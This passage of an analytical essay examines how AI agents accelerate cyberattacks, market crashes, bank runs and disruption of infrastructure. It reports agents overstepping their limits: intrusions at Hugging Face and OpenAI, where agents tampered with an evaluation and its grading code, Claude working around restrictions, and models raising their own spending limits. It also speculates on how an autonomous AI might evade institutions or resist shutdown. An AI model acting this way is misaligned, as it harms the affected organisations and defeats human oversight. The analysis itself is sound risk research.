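Two months later, on November 16, Google published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which described an attack with even less human involvement. According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), Google's analysts believe that AI ran the intrusion from start to finish. The system watched for new security patches in widely used web software, worked out which flaw each patch repaired, and attacked automatically. Judging by the stolen data, the targets were mainly French websites in media, entertainment and education.

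Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that Google had seen no fully autonomous attack of this kind when it published its previous report two months earlier. A person still had to set the system up, and a Russian comment in its files marked where that person should enter the access keys. It is therefore still a directed attack, in which somebody chose the aim and then left the agents to pursue it.

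A patch protects the customers who install it, but it also shows attackers what was wrong with the old version, which other customers are still running. Human attackers have long compared the two versions to find the flaw, but this takes skill and time. Google's analysts think attackers may now find it more efficient to use AI on published patches than to look for unknown flaws.

Attacks on previously unknown flaws have also increased. Google counted 22 such flaws that attackers were using in August 2026, up from a monthly rate of 11 earlier that year and an average of eight a month in 2025. August may be an outlier, and better detection would also raise the count. The number of attack programs in circulation is a worse measure. After the makers of the web language PHP patched two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work.

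Google has a commercial interest in the subject. On the same day, it published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes its AI defense product. GreyNoise and Blackpoint Cyber also sell security services. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency with less commercial interest, reached similar conclusions in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on November 24.

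Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, summarizes a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, often with software written to test a company's own defenses. The AI agents worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC judged that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. The agents also tried so many things that defenders could easily detect them, although the agency warned that later tools might be built for stealth.

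In 2025 the NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on systems without current security patches. The PaperCut campaign and the autumn's other attacks fit that forecast well, though it came true rather suddenly. As late as September 22, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

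City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure* reported that the NCSC also thought the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in attacks, already down to days, could shrink to hours. Riley notes that researchers using language models built working attacks on the PaperCut flaws within a day of disclosure. The criminal's agents needed less than four hours once they began, but they began four days after the disclosure. The forecast was right about how fast attackers could be, but the actual delay also depended on when an attacker decided to start.

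The forecast has been less accurate on detection so far. Electronic Specifier's *NCSC warns that AI will lead to more cyber attacks* reported that the agency expected AI to make attacks harder to detect by 2027, but the attacks of autumn 2026 were mostly easy to detect. There is still time for this to change, and an attacker who wants to go unnoticed can tell an agent to work slowly.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

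Some of the year's intrusions had no hostile operator. During security tests that summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys, according to Martin's September article. Nobody had asked these models to attack a real organization, but they found the same weaknesses as the criminals' agents did.

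The July break-in at Hugging Face by about 700 of OpenAI's agents was by far the largest of these incidents. The agents also attacked OpenAI itself. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents built on the work of others on July 19 to run commands on OpenAI's research computers. They changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code.

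The five agents were already running on OpenAI's equipment, so they did not need to rent a server or invent an identity. An AI developer is the easiest institution for its own agents to reach, but it is also the one best placed to switch them off if it notices in time.

Legal institutions responded much more slowly. California sued OpenAI on November 16, about four months after the attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The lawsuit came too late to stop the intrusion, but it may change how other companies run their tests over the following years.

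Anthropic's agents caused smaller incidents that took longer to become known. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude ran into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

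In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *Fortune* and *The Business Times* covered the incident in October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If filling in the form took the agent a minute, the tempo ratio was about 86,000, far higher than in the PaperCut campaign.

Yet the tip did little harm, because it ended up marked as spam. The agent's speed gained it little, since a tip has no effect until an investigator acts on it. Police who invite tips from the public must also expect false ones. The delay would have mattered more if the tip had been plausible and had named somebody, because detectives might have spent those two months investigating an innocent person.

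The agents in these incidents chose to intrude without a human telling them to, so the incidents are closer to a conflict with AI systems that have their own aims than the PaperCut campaign was. But they show little about whether agents could survive on their own, because the companies supplied the computers, electricity and models throughout.

### Why slow-patching organizations fare worst

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about what it calls trailing-edge organizations, which run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. A village school with one part-time technician would be an example. The paper argues that AI will hurt these organizations by making them worth attacking and giving them less time to defend themselves.

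An invented example shows how the first effect works. Suppose a criminal who breaks into a small library's network has a 2% chance of collecting a $10,000 ransom, so the attack is worth $200 on average. If it takes $500 worth of a skilled person's time, nobody will bother, even if the library neglects its security. If an agent can do the same work for $20, the attack becomes profitable. A bank whose data would bring in $50,000 on average was worth attacking at either price. Cheaper attacks therefore change the library's situation more than the bank's, even if neither has changed its defenses.

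The second effect depends on how long an organization takes to patch. An office that installed updates once a month would usually have been safe from the PaperCut attacks of 2023, which began about five weeks after the patch, but it would probably have patched too late in 2026. Matching what well-run companies did a few years ago is therefore no longer enough. On December 1, 2026, after AI models had solved the hardest of the UK's simulated networks, the NCSC urged organizations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

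The PaperCut victims are consistent with this argument but do not prove it. They included 21 charities and religious groups and 13 libraries and archives, compared with six financial or insurance firms. But libraries may be more likely than insurers to run PaperCut on a server that anyone can reach. GreyNoise did not sort the victims by size, and it does not know whether the attacker meant to demand ransoms, steal data or sell the access to someone else. Before AI agents existed, criminals already attacked thousands of small organizations at once whenever a flaw was easy enough to exploit automatically.

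Automating the defense is harder for these organizations than automating the attack is for criminals. Martin reports two reasons that David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gave in September. The first is that an attacking agent can tell whether its intrusion worked, while a defending agent can't tell whether a quiet day means that the defense worked or that nobody attacked. The second is that a failed attack does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad defensive move can shut down the service it was meant to protect.

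Suppose an agent can install patches within an hour, but one patch in 200 breaks something important. A company with a test system and a night shift finds the fault and reverses the change before morning, but the school may be without its printers, door locks or payroll for days. It is reasonable for a technician to wait a few days to see whether a patch causes trouble elsewhere, but AI has made waiting more dangerous. Chismon suggests judging each automated defense partly by how reversible it is, which would favor letting software cut off access to a print server but leaving decisions about the payroll to a person.

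A small organization can also have a larger one handle its patching. PaperCut sells a cloud version of its software, and the campaign hit only the versions that customers host themselves. A supplier that runs the software can patch it for every customer at once, so customers don't have to wait for a technician to be available. But they then all depend on one supplier, and a single successful attack on it could affect more of them than 31 hours of work did in September.

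### What researchers get to see

Much of this evidence exists because attackers were careless. The PaperCut operator left a directory of files open to the public. Google's analysts found the attackers' automated system on an exposed server. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, learned about another campaign when the attacking agent accidentally exposed its own home directory to the internet. An operator who avoided these mistakes would be much less likely to appear in a published report.

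Defenders can record only the attacks they detect, which weakens the finding that AI attacks are noisy. Suppose there are 100 noisy and 100 quiet attacks, and defenders detect 90% of the noisy ones and 10% of the quiet ones. They will know of 100 attacks, 90 of them noisy, and may conclude that 90% of AI attacks are noisy when only half are.

Selection can also make agents look more successful than they are, because breaches are publicized while blocked attempts leave only log entries that nobody reads. The PaperCut files are unusually valuable because the operator kept records of the failures. Without those records, we would know about the campaign's first 26 seconds but very little about the 291 targets on which it got stuck.

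The gap in the record is probably widest for AI systems pursuing their own aims. Criminals who want a ransom eventually have to make themselves known, but an agent that wanted to keep a foothold in a network would have no reason to. A patient one would leave few of the traces that led researchers to the campaigns of 2026. The absence of confirmed cases is some evidence that such agents are rare, because the known incidents of overreach were mostly clumsy and the developers did find them. But the false tip to the Philadelphia police went undetected or unreported for two months, even though the agent involved was not known to be hiding.

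## Automated trading and bank runs on record

Market accidents are easier to study than network intrusions, many of which researchers learned of only because the attackers were careless. Stock exchanges time-stamp every order, so regulators can reconstruct an accident almost second by second. Simple trading programs drove the Flash Crash of 2010 and nearly destroyed the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. In 2023, frightened customers brought down Silicon Valley Bank in two days by withdrawing their deposits. No AI agent took part in these three events, but in each one money moved faster than people could respond.

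Most features of financial markets favor fast software. Prices are public, a trade takes a fraction of a second, and no physical goods have to move. But exchanges and regulators write the rules, and they can halt trading and sometimes cancel trades. That makes finance the clearest test of whether rules can offset speed. If rules fail here, they are unlikely to work where institutions have less control.

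### The Flash Crash

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. At 2:32 that afternoon, with share prices already falling, an investment company began selling about $4.1 billion worth of futures on the S&P 500 share index (75,000 E-Mini contracts). It used a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, which took price and time into account, had lasted more than five hours.

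The weakness of the 9% rule was that trading volume can rise without new long-term buyers. Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass those contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, although no new long-term buyer has arrived. Something similar happened on May 6. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders (firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second) traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

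The E-Mini's price fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still change their orders during the halt. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

The five-second halt was too short for a committee to decide anything. It seems to have worked by interrupting a loop between programs, which gave other programs and a few alert traders a chance to offer to buy.

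Individual shares had no comparable halt across all exchanges, and some of the worst prices came after the futures had started to recover. Many trading firms' systems had paused automatically because prices were moving strangely. The pauses protected each firm but together removed buyers from the market. Some orders were then filled at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to be used, so shares in some large companies sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

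That evening, the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator agreed to cancel every trade priced more than 60% away from the security's price at 2:40. This cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. They could do it easily because US share trades then took three days to settle, so buyers had not yet paid.

The cancellations also created a risk for buyers, because nobody knew the cutoff during the crash. Someone who bought a $40 share for $15 lost the purchase, while someone who paid $17 kept it. A trader who bought at $15 and resold at $35 could lose the purchase but still owe the share. Firms told the investigators that they were less willing to trade because they didn't know which trades would stand, so the power to reverse trades may have driven away some of the buyers the market needed.

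The Chicago exchange disputed the emphasis on one seller, noting that the company sold more than half of its contracts while prices were already rising again. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including some on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year, but how much he contributed to the crash is still unclear. Regulators took nearly five months to explain a few minutes of trading, even though almost all of the market's activity could be observed.

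### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A trading halt triggered by the whole market's price cannot catch every runaway program. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a 2013 SEC order, describes the failure of Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares. In late July 2012, Knight was installing new software on eight servers, but a technician missed one. The new software reused a setting that had once activated an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The old function split a customer's order into smaller ones. It should have stopped when the order was complete, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the part that tracked how much of the order had been filled.

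When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. Getting rid of these positions brought its losses to more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had designed these messages as alerts and the staff did not usually read them. Once trading began, the staff could see that something was wrong but could not identify the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too and made the problem worse. A defending AI agent made a similar mistake in the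 network tests when it locked itself out.

An automatic limit on Knight's own positions would have stopped the trading without anyone having to diagnose the fault. At that morning's average pace, a limit of $300 million on unwanted positions would have halted the system after about two minutes. Knight had set limits on its capital but had not linked them to an automatic halt on these orders.

A market-wide circuit breaker would have helped little, because it is triggered by moves in an index. Knight was buying about as much as it was selling, so its trades moved some prices up and others down. Regulators had made the rules for canceling trades clearer and narrower after the Flash Crash, and the New York Stock Exchange canceled trades in only six companies, whose prices had moved by at least 30%. The people who had traded with Knight could therefore mostly keep their gains, and Knight had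 to seek a $400 million rescue from other firms within days.

### Whether halts calm markets

After 2010, regulators introduced pauses for individual shares and tightened the rules for halting the whole market. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) had already shown that traders who fear a halt may sell sooner. Suppose a fund has to raise cash today, the market is down 4.5%, and trading will stop at 5%. The fund sells immediately, which pushes the market closer to the 5% limit and gives other funds a reason to sell quickly too. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

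Trading halts seem to have accelerated two stock market falls in China in January 2016. A new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On the rule's first day, the market fell to the 7% limit within minutes of reopening after the first halt. The same thing happened three days later, in a session that lasted less than half an hour, and the regulator suspended the rule that night. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model in which a halt raises volatility and makes the price more likely to reach the limit once it is near. China's two limits were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to do so before the second.

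The US limits are 7%, 13% and 20%. In March 2020, the S&P 500 reached the 7% limit on four days, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded the following year that the halts had calmed the market, and it found no significant magnet effect. However, its members had helped to design the system, and the index closed below its level at the halt on three of the four days. The index never reached the 13% limit, so there was no collapse like the Chinese one.

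Neither case shows what prices would have done without a halt. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) comes closer by comparing pauses in individual US shares with similar price moves that did not lead to a pause. Pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders find a new price, but afterward volatility rose and the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices widened.

Pauses can also interfere with one another. On August 24, 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like shares. Some funds became harder to price because trading in some of the shares they held was paused.

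Trading halts are therefore better at stopping a feedback loop between machines than at stopping people who have decided to sell. They also need wide gaps between the limits that trigger them, and they must cover every exchange where the same asset trades. Traders in all these cases wanted to make money or avoid losing it, but an AI agent that wanted to cause disruption could push a price toward the limit because the halt would leave everyone else unable to trade.

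### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Banks promise to return most deposits on demand but lend much of the money out or put it into bonds. If enough customers withdraw their money at once, even a bank with valuable assets may run out of cash. Silicon Valley Bank was unusually exposed to a run because its customers were mostly technology companies advised by a small circle of investors, and 94% of its deposits were not federally insured.

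On the evening of Wednesday, March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss and needed new capital. On Thursday, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. The bank ended the day about $958 million short of cash, according to California's banking regulator. The bank expected requests for another $100 billion on Friday, and the regulator closed it that morning. Its customers were withdrawing money about 35 times as fast as those of Washington Mutual, a much larger bank that lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008.

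A bank in this position can borrow from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, if it hands over bonds as security. The Federal Reserve's review, led by Michael Barr, found that Silicon Valley Bank had not tested this arrangement and could not transfer enough bonds in time. The review also blamed supervisors, who had noticed weaknesses in the bank months earlier but acted slowly. Faster decisions on Thursday might still have come too late, but the bank could have prepared the bonds at any point in the previous year.

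Technology was only part of the reason the runs were so fast. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) uses records of payments between banks to identify 22 banks that suffered runs that month. The runs were driven by a small number of large depositors rather than by crowds of ordinary customers using phones. A treasurer who controls $50 million can withdraw as much in one transfer as thousands of households could together. Most of the 22 banks survived, mainly by borrowing.

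The authorities regained control during a weekend. On Sunday evening, the government guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had also failed, and the Federal Reserve announced a new lending program for other banks. The weekend acted as a circuit breaker because the main US systems for moving large sums were closed. President Roosevelt deliberately imposed a similar pause in March 1933 by shutting every American bank for a week, and customers brought much of their cash back after the banks reopened.

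A pause that depositors can see coming may instead speed up a run. From 2016, US rules let certain money market funds, which people use much like bank accounts, block withdrawals if their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that in March 2020 investors left faster as a fund approached that line. The SEC abolished the rule in 2023. Roosevelt's closure had no published trigger and applied to every bank, so nobody could avoid it by moving money to another bank.

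### What central banks have seen and what they fear

In 2026, several central bankers warned that AI agents could make market falls and bank runs worse if firms and customers gave the agents more freedom. Their evidence so far is mostly about how firms currently use agents.

Research by the Bank of England and another UK regulator found that 80% of the financial firms that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy", and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These are shares of firms, so they do not measure how much money the agents can move. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged in November that firms still made limited use of agents in functions on which the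 whole financial system depends.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, also said in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She worries that agents might respond to the same trigger in the same way and deepen a market fall. She asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a collapse, but she did not call for one. She also raised other possibilities, including building public policy aims into the agents' objectives.

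The Bank is studying this danger in simulations with other central banks. In April, Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that the Bank had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Simulations can show which designs make agents copy one another, but not how many firms will use those designs.

Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in 2024 that trading agents could collude in ways that evade detection (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025 he told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of *liquidity*, the ability to buy or sell without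 moving the price much (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

Simulated traders have learned to collude without exchanging messages, but nobody has documented AI agents doing so in a real market. A circuit breaker would probably miss such collusion, because traders who quietly hold back orders do not cause the sudden price fall that triggers a halt. The Flash Crash showed that liquidity can also vanish without collusion, when many firms' systems pause for sensible reasons.

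Barr, who had reviewed the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, discussed deposits on November 16 in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026). He reported that banks had seen AI agents trying to act in retail customers' accounts and could not verify that the customers had agreed. Charles (2026), in *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*, quotes the passage and notes that Barr did not name the banks. Some of these agents may have belonged to thieves, and others may have been assistants acting for the account's owner. A bank that cannot tell them apart has to choose between blocking its own customers and letting thieves in.

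Barr's larger fear is that agents will notice signs of trouble at a bank, or a better interest rate elsewhere, and move deposits immediately, causing "runs that unfold in minutes". No such run has happened. Suppose a bank has $20 billion in cash and customers ask to withdraw $42 billion, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank. The cash would last nearly five hours if the requests were spread evenly over ten hours, but less than five minutes if agents made them over ten minutes. In the faster run, the bank would have no time to arrange emergency loans, so it would need to have them ready beforehand.

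Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, cites technical obstacles and customers' inertia as reasons to doubt that agents will soon move consumers' deposits en masse. Business Quarter notes that some banks already restrict outside agents' access to accounts, which is one such obstacle. Inertia is a weaker reason for doubt, because an agent with standing instructions can act without its owner doing anything.

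Insurance offers better protection against panic, since a household with $10,000 in an insured account has little reason to flee. It may still move the money for a better rate, since switching from an account that pays 0.5% to one that pays 4% would earn $350 more a year. Banks that rely on customers not bothering to switch could therefore lose deposits quickly even when nobody is afraid.

Barr also said that generative AI was not yet widely used to make autonomous trading decisions. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he warned that traders who use a few models trained on overlapping data might all react alike, and that a shared flaw or manipulated inputs could then disrupt the market. Such a disruption could be deliberate, because someone who knew how a popular model reacts to certain news could invent that news.

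### Canceling trades and recalling payments

An exchange can cancel a trade because it knows both parties, its members have accepted its rules, and some time passes before anyone pays. That delay has shortened in the US, where share trades took three days to settle at the time of the Flash Crash and have taken one day since May 2024. Faster settlement reduces the risk that a buyer fails to pay, but it leaves less time to find and correct a mistake.

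Bank transfers are much harder to undo once the recipient has moved the money. In February 2016, hackers who had broken into Bangladesh's central bank sent payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank kept an account. They sent 35 orders, totaling nearly $1 billion, on a Thursday night, just before the weekend in Bangladesh. By the time staff there understood what had happened, the New York Fed had closed for its own weekend, and a public holiday in the Philippines caused further delay. Choosing when to strike gained the hackers several days without any need for faster software. The New York Fed blocked most of the orders, and another bank handling the transfers stopped $20 million after noticing a misspelled name. But $81 million reached accounts in Manila, and the thieves moved most of it through casinos.

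Governments can shift losses from fraud victims to others. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most victims tricked into sending a domestic transfer, up to £85,000. But the thief still keeps the money, so reimbursement does little to stop an attacker who wants funds.

Cryptocurrency usually has no institution that can reverse a payment. In 2016, an attacker used a flaw in an investment fund called The DAO to take ether, a cryptocurrency, worth at least $50 million. The fund's code kept the attacker from withdrawing it for about four weeks. During that time, most of the people who ran the currency's software agreed to rewrite its records and return the money. In February 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. They began moving the money almost at once, and nobody rewrote the records to return it.

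AI agents already use this kind of money. Charles reports more than 138 million transactions by AI bots through a payment system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. A spending limit acts as a circuit breaker for one account, but only if the agent can't change it. Charles also reports that nine out of ten AI models were able to raise their own spending limits, without human permission, on wallets from another company, Circle.

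An AI system acting on its own aims would have strong reasons to prefer cryptocurrency to shares and bank deposits, which would leave it dependent on institutions that check identities, freeze accounts and cancel trades. With cryptocurrency, it could buy computing power from any supplier that did not ask who was buying. Institutions could still intervene when it exchanged the currency for dollars or bought from a law-abiding company, but only if they recognized the payment before it went through.

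## Logistics and physical operations on record

An AI system might pay for computing power with cryptocurrency, but the computers need electricity that people generate and buildings that people repair. *Disrupting* a physical system, such as a port, means stopping it from working. *Controlling* it means making it do what the attacker wants, such as releasing a particular container to a particular truck. *Replacing* it means doing all of the port's work without its workers, including greasing the cranes. Nearly all the attacks on record are disruptions. In the most expensive ones, the machines were undamaged but stopped because the software that schedules and tracks their work had stopped.

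### Maersk without computers

On June 27, 2017, a malicious program called NotPetya disabled the computers of Maersk, a Danish company with about 15% of the world's container-ship capacity. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) attributes it to Russian military intelligence, which hid it in accounting software that Ukrainian companies used for their taxes. From there it copied itself across networks without human direction, collecting passwords as it spread, so one unpatched computer could expose others that had the latest updates. It displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had kept no record of the codes needed to unlock the files.

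Maersk's ships sailed normally throughout the cyberattack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (2017). The disruption was on shore, where terminal staff need software to track which container is in which stack and which truck has come for it. Some terminals could not move cargo for up to two days, and Maersk's terminal in Los Angeles, the largest in that port, stayed closed until July 1. Employees improvised with WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes. In New York and New Jersey, the phones and the gate system also failed, and workers went back to paper documents.

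Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that the company had no IT for ten days. In that time its staff and partners installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications, which he thought would normally take six months, according to iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*. The volume of cargo fell by only 20%, and people handled the rest by hand. These are the company's own figures, and "ten days" probably covers only what Maersk needed to operate. Deloitte, which sent more than 130 people to help, puts the full rebuild at five weeks in *Delivering sustainable transformation*. Maersk's final estimate of the damage, in a company statement reprinted by Shipping Position, was $250–300 million.

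Luck also helped Maersk recover. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that NotPetya had wiped every copy of the directory that controlled access to Maersk's computer systems, except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline before the attack. The internet connection there was too slow to send the data, so employees carried the hard drive containing it to Britain by plane.

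NotPetya destroyed data but left Maersk its ships, cranes and experienced dockworkers, so the company could still work by hand. Some other victims had a harder time. FedEx's European subsidiary TNT was still relying on manual processes six weeks later, and the attack cost FedEx $400 million. The drug company Merck lost about $670 million and could not fill some orders for vaccines, which cannot be made by hand. The advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because it had never fully integrated its computer systems, which kept the malware from reaching all of them.

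Crosignani and colleagues found that the customers of eight large victim companies lost an estimated $7.3 billion in profits, four times what the companies themselves lost. The losses fell mainly on customers with few alternative suppliers. The study found no significant effect on the victims' suppliers or on the customers' customers, so the financial harm seems to have spread only to the victims' direct customers.

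### Jaguar Land Rover's idle factories

The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) was out of action for much longer. Hackers got into its systems at the end of August 2025, and the company first responded by shutting down all of its systems worldwide. JLR's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) describes the shutdown as a precaution. JLR itself therefore stopped the factories to contain the intruders, and nobody outside the company can tell how much damage this avoided.

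*Cyber-Attack Pushes JLR Into £485m Quarterly Loss* (Lidhoo and Thakkar, 2025) describes how the shutdown left highly automated production lines idle through September. Some office work could continue. Dealers had been unable to register new cars on September 1, when Britain issues new number plates and demand peaks, but one dealer told Autocar two days later that registrations were now going through by hand. Assembly was harder to continue because a line that builds cars to order may fit a diesel engine to one car and a hybrid system to the next, and workers depend on software to tell them which parts belong to which car.

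Before restarting its factories, JLR restored much of its capacity to process invoices and began bringing back the warehouse that supplies spare parts, according to its *Statement on Cyber Incident* of September 25, 2025. That let it pay suppliers and keep existing cars on the road. Production resumed in stages from October 8 and returned to normal by mid-November, about 11 weeks after the cyberattack. JLR then needed more time to ship cars to distant markets (JLR, 2026), and repairing software could not shorten that delay.

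Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) spent £196 million directly on the cyber attack, according to JLR (2025). It also reported a quarterly loss of £485 million before tax and exceptional items, compared with a profit of £398 million a year earlier, though US tariffs contributed to the loss. ITPro's *Former NCSC head says the Jaguar Land Rover attack* reports that the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates such events, estimated the cost to the country at £1.6–2.1 billion, most likely £1.9 billion. The attack affected about 5,000 businesses, and JLR bore more than half the cost, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*.

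Unlike NotPetya, this attack clearly threatened suppliers. JLR quickly set up a £500 million scheme to pay them early, and secured a £1.5 billion government-guaranteed loan for itself. The length of the stoppage may explain the difference. A small firm that makes seats for one customer might survive two weeks without orders, but paying wages for five weeks with no income could ruin it.

The tempo ratio leaves out most of the JLR incident because it covers only the time until the institution responds. JLR responded within days, then spent 11 weeks recovering. Its shutdown was protective but took five weeks to reverse. For physical operations, the time an institution needs to restart safely can matter more than the time it needs to react.

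People carried out both attacks, and nobody has shown that AI played a part in either. Cheap agents could increase the number of companies that stop at once. JLR could borrow billions and hire specialists because other manufacturers were working normally. If 50 of them had stopped in the same month, they would have competed for the same lenders and incident-response firms. Those firms were already turning callers away in November 2026.

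### Pumps and valves on the internet

An attacker can also target machinery through its *programmable logic controllers*, small, rugged computers that monitor equipment such as pumps and valves or switch it on and off. In April 2026, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*, by the FBI, CISA and other agencies, warned that hackers were attacking controllers that anyone could reach from the internet. According to CSIS's *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, the attacks caused disruption and financial losses at an unstated number of organizations, and the hackers manipulated the data on operators' screens.

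A larger wave of attacks hit American water utilities at the end of July. The attackers changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, so the utilities could no longer monitor or operate them. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) says that incidents reported to the FBI included flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. Some utilities told customers to boil their water. Water Online's *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat* reports incidents in at least a dozen states and more than 30 targeted systems in Minnesota. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 100 targeted systems in July, according to Abdullahi's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (2026). Only some of these suffered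 disruption. Jones's *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (2026) reported in August that investigators suspected groups linked to Iran.

The same intrusion harmed some utilities much more than others. A utility that lost a controller used only for monitoring could no longer see what its equipment was doing, but its pumps kept running. Where the controller operated the equipment, the harm depended largely on whether staff could take over by hand. Lyngaas (2026) reported at the time, in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, that several utilities did this, and CISA (2026) mentions "sustained manual operations".

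Some utilities did not know everything that was connected to their own systems. CISA warned that even well-run ones might have cellular modems that a contractor had installed and never documented. Anyone scanning the internet could find such a modem, so the attackers could know this part of the system better than its owner did. Contractors had also set up several victims' networks in much the same way, which may have let the attackers reuse a method that had worked on one of them. In the PaperCut campaign, differences between networks had stopped many of the attacks.

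Locking operators out is disruption rather than control. The closest case to control was an organization that found altered programs in its controllers at several sites, though the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency did not report what the changes did. An attacker can change the password the same way on any controller of the same model, but running a waterworks requires knowing what each valve does in that plant, which fits Slayton's argument that precise physical effects are expensive. Some controllers also have a physical key switch that blocks changes to their programs while it is in the "run" position, and a remote attacker cannot turn it.

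AI has started to reduce the expertise these attacks require. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA and other agencies, August 2026) describes attackers who used AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against another brand of controller. The agencies regarded this as reconnaissance and preparation and reported no physical damage from it.

These were directed attacks, and the motive behind them may not apply to an AI system with its own aims. Unlike a hacker in Iran, an AI running in a Minnesota data center may well depend on the local power supply and on local water for cooling, so a general breakdown would harm it too. Such a system would have more reason to want control, or to disrupt only the people trying to switch it off.

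### The outages of November 2026

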